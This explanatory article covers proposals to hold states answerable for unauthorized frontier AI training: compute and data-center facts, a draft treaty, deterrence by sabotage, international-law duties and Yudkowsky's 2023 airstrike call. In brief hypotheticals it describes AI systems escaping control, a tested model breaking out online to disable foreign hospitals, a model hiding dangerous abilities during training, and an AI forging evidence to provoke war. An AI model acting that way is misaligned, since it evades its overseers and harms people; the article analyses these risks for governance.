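# Proposals to hold host states answerable for unauthorized frontier AI training

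## What a host state would be answerable for

Private companies train most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers. Since 2023, several writers on AI have proposed that the state where a data center is located should answer to other states if it carries out, permits or fails to stop training that they judge too dangerous. The proposed consequences range from legal claims and the loss of chip supplies to inspections, sabotage and airstrikes.

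The proposals rest on the view that unauthorized frontier AI training endangers people far from where it happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Its main fear is that a future system would escape human control and everyone would die. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even a state that kept control of a very capable AI could use it to threaten the survival of its rivals. Experts disagree about the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

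### Why training has an address

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and a frontier training run produces a model at or near the most capable level of its time. The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second.

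According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that many. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which are chips Nvidia designed for AI work. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, so 100,000 of them running at top speed would take about 58 days to train Grok 4. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their top speed for weeks.

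Chips that work on the same model have to exchange data constantly, so companies pack them close together. One common type of rack, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid carries the heat out to large chillers beside the building. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers alone could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and a building time of 1 to 3.6 years before a site reaches its first gigawatt.

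A project like this needs land, permits, a grid connection or its own power plant, thousands of construction workers, and chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The practical case for addressing the host state is that its government can refuse or cut off most of what the project needs, and can use courts and police against a firm that disobeys. Foreign governments have much less control over the firm unless they control its chip supply.

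On present numbers, a scheme to hold host states answerable would concern few states, mainly the United States. Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but it would be 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The chips have mostly gone to countries with large power supplies. According to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together have less computing power than the New Carlisle site, and it finds no major known site in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

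A training run is harder to link to a state than the size of the buildings suggests. Satellites can show a data center's chillers but not what its chips are computing. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know who is using a data center once it is running, and that one site can handle many jobs for many customers. A government that has granted every permit may know no more than outsiders do unless it requires firms to report. Public data on the buildings is also incomplete. In September 2026, the public database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, across 86 sites.

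More than one state may also qualify as the host. "Host state" here means the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, a developer trains an AI system or an owner houses the chips for it. A company with headquarters in one country may build data centers in another, as Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* points out. Amazon, for example, has data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. If an American firm trained a frontier model at such a site, the local government could shut off the power and the US government could give orders to the firm, so either government could be held answerable. A developer could also split one training run between sites in several countries. Epoch AI sees no technical need for that in the near term, since single sites are growing fast enough, but it thinks firms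 might still do it to use spare power.

### What "unauthorized" can mean

No body now authorizes AI training worldwide. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Their task is to assess evidence and build agreement between countries, not to issue permits. The United States sees no need for global controls, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards, and who should set them.

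On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and President Trump also signed it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that each company's board would be in charge of its audits, and that the commitment gives no government body the job of collecting reports or penalizing a company that breaks its word.

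A firm that starts a very large training run today may break a national law, but no worldwide system exists to authorize such runs. "Unauthorized training" therefore has a meaning only under proposed schemes, where it is training that breaks a limit set by a treaty or by a group of states prepared to enforce it. The limit is usually a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a run needs monitoring or is forbidden. Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

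A treaty binds only the states that join it, which are called its parties. A state that hasn't joined, or non-party, cannot breach the treaty, but several proposals would still disadvantage it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and parties would deny such chips to everyone else. One of the main disputes about these schemes is whether states may treat non-parties this way, and how far they may go.

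Most of the proposals aim to prevent or control superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues use a narrower test in their draft treaty, under which an AI is superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can run that test safely or tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft relies on a presumption. If a developer exceeds the draft's limits without explicit authorization, the parties are to assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what a developer intended. The definition makes no exception for harmless purposes, so a company training an oversized model for such a purpose would fall under the same presumption unless it got authorization first.

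### Three demands

The proposals ask up to three different things of a host state. Article I of Scher and colleagues' draft contains all of them.

The simplest obligation is that the state must not train unauthorized frontier AI systems itself, whether in a military project or a government laboratory. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but they expect that to change if governments come to see superintelligence as strategically valuable. A breach would be the state's own act, so its government could not blame a private firm.

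A state must also stop private firms from doing the training, and for now this matters most, since private firms do most of the work at the frontier. In the draft, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Read literally, this makes a state answerable for the result, so a government that had passed a law and hired inspectors but been deceived would still have failed. A duty of due diligence is milder, because it requires only reasonable steps to keep activity under the state's jurisdiction from seriously harming other states. Some legal scholars think states already have duties of this general kind. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that a state must guard against threats from AI whether a public body or a private enterprise controls the system's design.

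Finally, a state must not obstruct others who act against violators. In the draft, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" that other parties take to prevent the development of superintelligence by or within non-party states. This goes further than the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), on which Scher and colleagues modeled the article. Under the NPT, states with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them over or help other states get them. Scher and colleagues argue that a promise not to help is too weak here, because a single success anywhere could be fatal to everyone. How much the article demands of a state depends on which measures count as "reasonable". Few governments would object to enforcing an export ban, but the draft's measures go up to military force, and a government would find it much harder to stand aside while other parties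 sabotaged a data center in an allied country.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask for something similar without a treaty. They expect rival states to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). To keep it stable, they want host states to build data centers far from population centers, which would make an attack less deadly, and to let rivals see into the facilities.

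The three demands can fall on different governments. The U.S. government could fail in any of the three ways. A small state that rents land and power to a foreign firm would mainly have to police the firm. A state with no frontier data center could obstruct others by letting chips pass through. Epoch AI, for example, found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China via Malaysia.

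### The comparison with harboring terrorists

On the evening of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush (2001) promised in his *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks* to make "no distinction" between the attackers and those who harbored them. Nine days later, in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, Bush (2001) told the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan, to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, permanently close every terrorist training camp and let Americans verify the closures, or share the terrorists' fate. He added that the United States would regard any nation that continued to harbor terrorists as a hostile regime. The AI proposals have much the same structure. They hold a government answerable for what private people do on its soil, require it to shut down certain sites and in many cases to admit inspectors, and penalize the state itself if it refuses.

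This comparison comes from an analyst, and most of the people behind the AI proposals do not make it. Scher and colleagues draw on arms control, citing the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. Hendrycks and colleagues start from nuclear deterrence.

The two cases also differ in important ways. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people before the United States made its demands, whereas a given training run may never hurt anyone. Lawyers dispute the legal basis for using force even in the terrorism case. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state that has been attacked by an armed group may use force against the group on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if that state will not or cannot deal with the threat. Terranova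 calls this reading of the right of self-defense controversial, and it requires an armed attack, which a training run is not. The Taliban also could not deter an American invasion, while the two leading hosts of frontier training both have nuclear weapons.

### Five questions for every proposal

Bush's ultimatum specified what the Taliban had to do and what would happen if they refused. Proposals for AI may not be as specific, so it helps to ask five questions about each one.

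1. What does the host state owe? It may owe a result or only a reasonable effort, and it may have agreed to this in a treaty or have had the duty pressed on it by others.
2. What counts as a breach? A FLOP threshold is easy to state but goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would, three years on, achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. "An aggressive bid for dominance", the conduct that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter, does not go out of date, but rivals can disagree about whether it has happened.
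3. Who detects it? Satellite images can reveal a large building full of chips. To learn what the chips are doing, other states need inspectors on the site, devices in the hardware, informers or spies.
4. Who decides that a breach has occurred? It could be a court, a treaty body or simply the state that feels threatened. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a council made up at first of the United States and China would oversee a technical body, and each could veto that body's decisions. The two states with the most to answer for would thus also have the most say.
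5. What follows, and until when? States can lift sanctions once a government complies, but they cannot undo an airstrike. If nobody has said what would end a penalty, the host state has little reason to give way. Limits on training need an end point as well. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping theirs until researchers have a record, years long, of solving the problem of making AI systems safe, and they think this could take decades.

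## What existing international law asks of a host state

Even without a new treaty, states have some general duties toward one another. Rules on attribution determine when a company's conduct counts as the state's own. When it does not, a legal complaint against a host state would mostly depend on the duty of due diligence.

### When a lab's conduct counts as the state's

The usual starting point on attribution is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The obligations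 themselves have to come from outside the articles, usually from treaties or from customary law, the practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

A complainant must show both that the training is attributable to the state and that it breached one of the state's obligations. If a government trained an enormous model in its own laboratory, the training would clearly be an act of the state, but it would not by itself breach any general rule of international law.

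Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct is generally not attributable to the state, even if the state grants the company permits or tax breaks. The main exception is Article 8, which covers anyone acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that broke the law.

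In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, set a strict test for when a state controls a group it supports. The United States had armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for all the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. In the Tadić case in 1999, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control". The International Law Commission points out that they were deciding an individual's criminal responsibility rather than a state's responsibility.

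Under the Nicaragua standard, a lab's training runs are not attributable to a state just because its government subsidizes the lab and buys its products. A run probably is attributable if a defense ministry orders a particular model and specifies how to train it. The ministry might instead order a model below some agreed limit, which the lab then secretly exceeds. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally bear the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If the lab was under the state's effective control, however, the run is attributable even if the lab ignored an order. A government laboratory's official work is attributable even when its staff disobey orders.

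Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which handled claims after the 1979 revolution, declined to attribute to Iran a state-owned oil company's seizure of property, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals attributed a company's conduct to the state where there was evidence that the state had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result. For a state-owned AI lab, the question about each training run would be whether the state had used its control of the lab to bring that run about.

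Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. A government would be in a similar position if it took over a lab halfway through a dangerous run and ordered the staff to continue, but not if it only praised the lab.

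The same conduct can be attributed to several states at once, so if two states host a training run, both could be responsible, each only for what it did or failed to do.

### The duty to take care

Due diligence does not depend on attribution. The state answers for its own failure to act, and the company's conduct remains the company's.

The Trail Smelter arbitration concerned a private Canadian company whose smelter in British Columbia released sulfur dioxide that damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal stated that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal awarded compensation, ordered monitoring instruments and set limits on the smelter's emissions. However, Canada had already agreed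 to the arbitration and accepted liability for earlier damage.

Corfu Channel (1949) extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It added that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but that a victim with no access to the evidence may rely more freely on inference. Albania kept a close watch on that coast, so the Court inferred that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing.

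The 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment shows that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent acts that are not attributable to it. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The ICJ applied the effective-control test again and found that the killings were not attributable to Serbia. It still held that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because its government had great influence over the killers, knew of a serious risk and did nothing. The duty was one of conduct rather than result, so a state had to use all means reasonably available to it and could not excuse itself by arguing that they would have failed anyway. The Court warned that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention and not laying down a general law of prevention.

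The fullest recent account of due diligence is in the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 23, 2025, which the United Nations published as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The court said that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. What this requires depends on the circumstances, including the state's capabilities, and the standard is stricter when the possible harm is more likely or more serious. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that a state may breach its duties by regulating private actors inadequately. The opinion is not binding, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* stresses that all 15 judges supported it and that it carries substantial legal weight.

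If this standard covered frontier AI, the United States and China would have to do the most because they are the most capable hosts. A small state that rents land to a foreign lab would have to do less, but it could not plausibly claim to know nothing about a data center that uses a large part of its electricity.

It is unclear whether the standard covers frontier AI. Trail Smelter and the climate opinion concern the environment, and most of the harm people fear from AI is not environmental. Corfu Channel is broader, but governments disagree about how it applies to computers. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes due diligence as well established in international law. But in cybersecurity, states have recognized it as part of a voluntary framework. A host state could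 therefore accept the general principle but deny any binding duty over software.

### An example: harm in another state

Suppose a company in state A trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. During a test, the model gets onto the internet through a badly configured connection and disables hospital computers in state B, and several patients die. Six months earlier, the company had reported to A's regulator that the model was attacking systems outside its assigned tests. The regulator asked two questions and closed the file. The company acted on its own, so B has to show that A failed in its duty of care.

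**Knowledge.** The report makes A's knowledge easy to prove. Without it, B would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, as Britain did in Corfu Channel. The analogy to that case is weaker than it looks, because a coast guard can see people laying mines, while officials who know that a data center exists, and even who is using it, may have no idea what a model can do. B could reply that A should have known, since a careful government would require labs to report dangerous test results. But this argument works only if due diligence already includes a reporting system for AI, and no court has said that it does.

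**Foreseeability.** State A did not have to foresee which hospital the model would attack. It probably only had to foresee that a model with this record might damage computers abroad. If the model had behaved well in every test, State A would have a much better defense. The cases that most worry AI safety researchers, such as a model that hides a dangerous ability until after training, are harder to judge.

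A had a regulator, and the regulator read the report, so B would have to identify something more that A could reasonably have done, such as ordering an outside audit or suspending the tests until the company had cut the internet connection. In climate law, the ICJ could judge what is reasonable by drawing on treaties, scientific reports and decisions by conferences of states, but there is much less to draw on for frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* argues that diverging national rules also make it harder for governments and companies to work from shared rules on responsibility when harm crosses borders. If A's rules were no worse than those of most other states, B would have trouble arguing that they were unreasonable.

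**Causation.** International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) divides causation into two parts. Factual causation asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct. Legal causation asks whether the link is direct, foreseeable and significant enough to justify responsibility. Here the conduct is A's failure to regulate, so B has to show what would have happened if the regulator had acted. The company might have fixed the connection, but it might also have ignored the order, or another lab's model might have found the same weakness in the hospital's software a week later. If B cannot prove causation, a court can find that A breached its duty and still owes no compensation. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but refused compensation for that failure, because it could not be sufficiently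 certain that Serbia would have averted the killings by doing its duty.

**Remedy.** If B proves its case, A must end any continuing breach and make reparation for the injury. B can also ask for guarantees that A will not repeat the breach. In this case, A might have to reform its inspections and pay for the deaths and the damage to the hospitals.

B would then need somewhere to bring the claim. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, either for that case or in advance. Of the two leading hosts, the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, and China has no such acceptance in force. B could therefore sue either one there only if that state agreed or a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction. Even a binding judgment may bring little. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain compensation in 1949, and the two governments did not settle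 the matter until 1992.

### When training has harmed nobody yet

Most of the proposals for frontier AI aim to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. If their supporters are right that such a model could kill everyone, a claim for compensation afterward would be useless. Trail Smelter is a poor precedent for these proposals because the farmers in that case could point to damaged crops, while someone who objects to a training run may have only a forecast that other experts dispute.

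Article 14 of the Commission's articles also poses a technical obstacle, because a state that has to prevent an event breaches its obligation only when the event occurs. The ICJ followed this approach in the Bosnian case. Serbia's duty to act began when it learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but it would not have been responsible for failing to prevent genocide if none had happened. Applied to AI, this rule would let a reckless host state avoid responsibility if, by luck, the event it had to prevent did not occur.

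The climate opinion partly addresses the problem. In it, the ICJ says a state must act when there is a risk of significant future harm, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The Court tells states to consider long-term risks and to weigh probability and severity together, and the passage sets no minimum probability. The International Law Commission's separate articles on transboundary harm, also from 2001, similarly count a small chance of disaster as a risk. So a government could not dismiss a 1% chance of catastrophe just because it was small.

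A state can also break international law simply by failing to assess a risk. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had done so by building a road beside the San Juan River without first assessing the likely effects on Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm. By analogy, B might complain before any accident that A had let a lab start an exceptionally risky run without an assessment, or that A had refused to consult its neighbors. But the only remedy for the missing assessment in 2015 was the Court's declaration that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully, so a similar ruling against A might not stop the run.

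Three problems remain, and the first is evidence. For climate change, the ICJ relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which it considers the best available science. AI has a new UN scientific panel but no comparable body of settled findings, and a host state can cite serious researchers who doubt that its labs are creating a catastrophic risk. The ICJ also said that a precautionary approach should guide states, which helps B when the science is uncertain, but B would still need to show more than a theoretical possibility of harm.

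Another difficulty is the scope of the Commission's articles on transboundary harm, which apply to activities that risk causing damage through their physical consequences. The articles easily cover a data center's pollution. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a study of 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025, applies the law on transboundary harm to the projects' carbon emissions and use of scarce water. The articles are much harder to apply to a copied model that helps someone abroad make a weapon, because the damage comes about through software and other people's decisions.

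Due diligence requires a host state to take appropriate measures, which need not include a ban. The state may argue that licensing, security rules and testing meet this standard and that the run can continue. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP cannot be derived from the standard. The duty to prevent serious risk therefore gives other states an argument for assessment and supervision, but only a weak one for stopping a run.

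### Proposals to build on these duties

Several lawyers want to develop this area of law without waiting for a catastrophe. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. The warnings could also matter in a legal dispute, because a government can hardly claim ignorance of a danger that the heads of its own largest labs had announced. However, general warnings would not prove that a particular training run was dangerous.

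Koh has already tried one way of developing the law without a treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement and that the group plans to address AI. Such statements can influence courts and foreign ministries, but they do not bind any state.

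Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that developers can build and release frontier AI under constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, a due diligence claim against a host state would be considerably stronger, because the state could no longer say it had no practical way to supervise its labs, and a court could ask whether it had required the audits. Governments would still have to adopt any such model, since a method of auditing training does not by itself create a duty to use it.

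Luo (2026) argues that states should manage the risk of hostile AI operations that stay below the level of open conflict before they cause harm. Due diligence would be the legal basis, and the practical tool would be compute governance, meaning the use of chips and computing services to oversee AI. Luo opposes relabeling these operations as uses of force just to close a gap in the law, and also opposes relying only on liability after the harm. Luo's bibliography includes a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for a "know-your-customer" scheme, under which companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are. Such a rule would help a host state find out about a risky project in time, but it would do less about a well-known lab that openly trains a dangerous model in its own data center.

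Human rights law provides another possible basis. In 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on states' duties when AI is "designed, developed, procured, sold, deployed or operated", according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The report calls for systematic checks to prevent, assess and remedy risks. Its scope includes training, which supports the argument from the right to life in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. But a state owes human rights duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how far those duties protect people abroad.

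Under any of these approaches, a state could not escape all responsibility by staying out of a future AI treaty. In the climate opinion, the ICJ held that customary duties also bind states outside the climate treaties. Such a state may meet those duties by cooperating in an equivalent way, but it must show that its policies are adequate. A court might reason similarly about AI if most states had joined a treaty and a clear customary duty existed, but neither condition holds now.

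### What an injured state may do

If a host state breaches its duty and refuses to put things right, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to the host's breach. For example, B might stop honoring an agreement that gives A's airlines landing rights. If no treaty obliged B to sell A chipmaking equipment, B could stop selling it even if A had breached no duty, because stopping would break no rule.

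The International Law Commission's articles place strict conditions on countermeasures. B may use them only to make A comply, not to punish it. B must first call on A to meet its obligations and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and B must end them once A complies. If a court later finds that A had done enough, B will itself have broken the law.

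That risk is greatest when nobody has been hurt. B would have to show that A had already breached a duty by letting the training go ahead, and that B was an injured state rather than one of many concerned states. The Commission left open whether states that have suffered no injury of their own may take countermeasures on behalf of others, so a danger to the whole world does not automatically entitle every state to take them.

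Under Article 50, a countermeasure may suspend an ordinary obligation between two states, but it may not affect the UN Charter's prohibition on force. Otherwise any government that believed another had broken a treaty could use force on its own judgment. The ICJ rejected a milder form of self-help in Corfu Channel. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the deaths.

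Hacking a data center is harder to classify. A temporary disruption that damages nothing might qualify as a countermeasure if A had breached an obligation and B met the other conditions. Permanently destroying the only copy of a model would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that countermeasures be reversible. An airstrike could not qualify and would need authorization from the UN Security Council or a valid claim of self-defense.

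## The 2023 call to enforce a training ban by airstrike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME on March 29, 2023, that governments should be ready to bomb a data center in another country to stop a large training run. A reporter asked about his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, at a White House press briefing soon afterward.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

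Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. He did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Owners of large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train most large models, would have to shut them down. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system and lower the cap over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. They would also track every GPU sold and quickly make agreements to prevent the banned work from moving to other countries.

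Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and allied nuclear powers to make clear that they were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

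Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. He denied this on March 31, saying that the strike would use conventional weapons and that the risk he accepted was nuclear retaliation by the country attacked. The original wording supports him, since the only attack it mentions is an airstrike, but he had not specified who might start the nuclear exchange.

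The proposal set strict obligations for host states but left most other details vague. Yudkowsky did not specify the compute ceiling in FLOP or name a body to decide whether a country had exceeded it. Building a cluster would be enough to provoke a strike, so a host state could lose a data center that had not yet trained anything. The ban had no end date, and Yudkowsky thought learning to make superhuman AI safe could well take 30 years or more.

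### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not set out his argument formally, but it can take this form:

1. If anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans with methods like today's, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.
2. Nobody can calculate in advance which training run will produce such an AI, and a lab might cross the line without noticing. The ban therefore has to cover all large runs, including ones that look harmless.
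3. An AI trained in one country could kill people in every other country, so a single violation anywhere could kill everyone.
4. A country may refuse to join the ban and ignore all diplomacy. Destroying its data center may then be the only way to stop the training.
5. Extinction would be worse than a nuclear war.

Under the 2023 proposal, the states behind the ban should be willing to destroy a data center in a country that has not joined, even if that country might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

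The argument depends most on the third premise. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that shutting down 5% of AI research would save nobody, because the other researchers would reach the same point slightly later. Data centers in Iceland could produce a fatal AI even if every other country had banned them. By contrast, campaigners who stop a coal-fired power plant from being built keep its carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere. If AI worked the same way, a coalition that had closed 95% of the world's large clusters would have removed most of the danger and would have little reason to risk a war over the rest.

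People who agree that one violation *could* kill everyone can still disagree about how likely that is, and therefore about the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike on a particular host has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. The expected death toll is then 5% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the strike would be expected to save more lives than it takes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points.

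Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the obvious result of building superhuman AI under present conditions, so for him a cluster capable of building it would easily pass the test. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10%, spread over 50 large clusters, would assign each an average of 0.2 percentage points and reject the strike. Under a working ban, the violator might be the only one still training large models, and its share of the remaining risk would be much larger, but it might also be years behind the pre-ban frontier. People who give weight to future generations would accept a strike for a smaller reduction in risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

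### Risking nuclear war for an uncertain danger

VICE objected that nuclear weapons exist and have known effects, while an AI that kills everyone is hypothetical. An airstrike by the United States or China on the other's territory would start a war, and a full nuclear exchange between them would kill billions of people. The objection also relied on VICE's view that the most advanced AI systems of the time were "stochastic parrots" with no mind of their own. AI has become far more capable since 2023, which weakens that part of the objection but does not show that extinction is nearly certain.

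Yudkowsky did not claim that the policy was safe. In a note added on March 30, he wrote that people could reasonably argue that the ban did not justify the force it would require, and that he had been frank about that force to help them make the argument. His defense depends on his first premise, that the risk from AI is large. Many others concerned about AI consider the risk small but worth attention because the stakes are high.

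Some of those people argued that his policy would undermine its own justification. If governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it, they would also spend enormous sums on safety research. They could impose sanctions on a country that refused to join, cut off its chip supply or try to cut its internet connections. AI would then be less dangerous than it is now, which would reduce the benefit of a strike.

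Yudkowsky's defenders replied that, under his proposal, governments would first ask the country to stop, then use diplomacy and sanctions, then threaten force, and attack only if all of that failed. The TIME article does not list these stages, but nothing in it excludes them.

This reply narrows the disagreement to a single case. Suppose two treaties differ only in that one commits its parties to strike even a nuclear-armed country as a last resort. They lead to different actions only if such a country builds a forbidden cluster and nothing short of force will stop it. The parties must then risk nuclear war under the stricter treaty or tolerate the training run under the milder one. Choosing between the treaties requires an estimate of how dangerous that cluster is, which nobody can reliably make. The 10% that Scher and colleagues cite as a common estimate of extinction risk is for AI as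 a whole. Without strong evidence about the cluster, the objection succeeds against a policy of striking nuclear-armed states.

The intelligence could also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. One critic pointed out that a hostile AI could start a war between nuclear powers by spreading false evidence of a secret cluster, without building anything. A defender answered that a world containing such an AI would already be lost. That answer does not cover honest mistakes or evidence forged by a government. Yudkowsky's article contains no procedure for checking intelligence before an attack.

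### Countries that never agreed

Yudkowsky largely conceded the objection that his policy would bind states without their consent. In his note of March 31, he agreed that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and he called a declared intention to strike a state that had not signed "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He saw no alternative, because he thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would never work.

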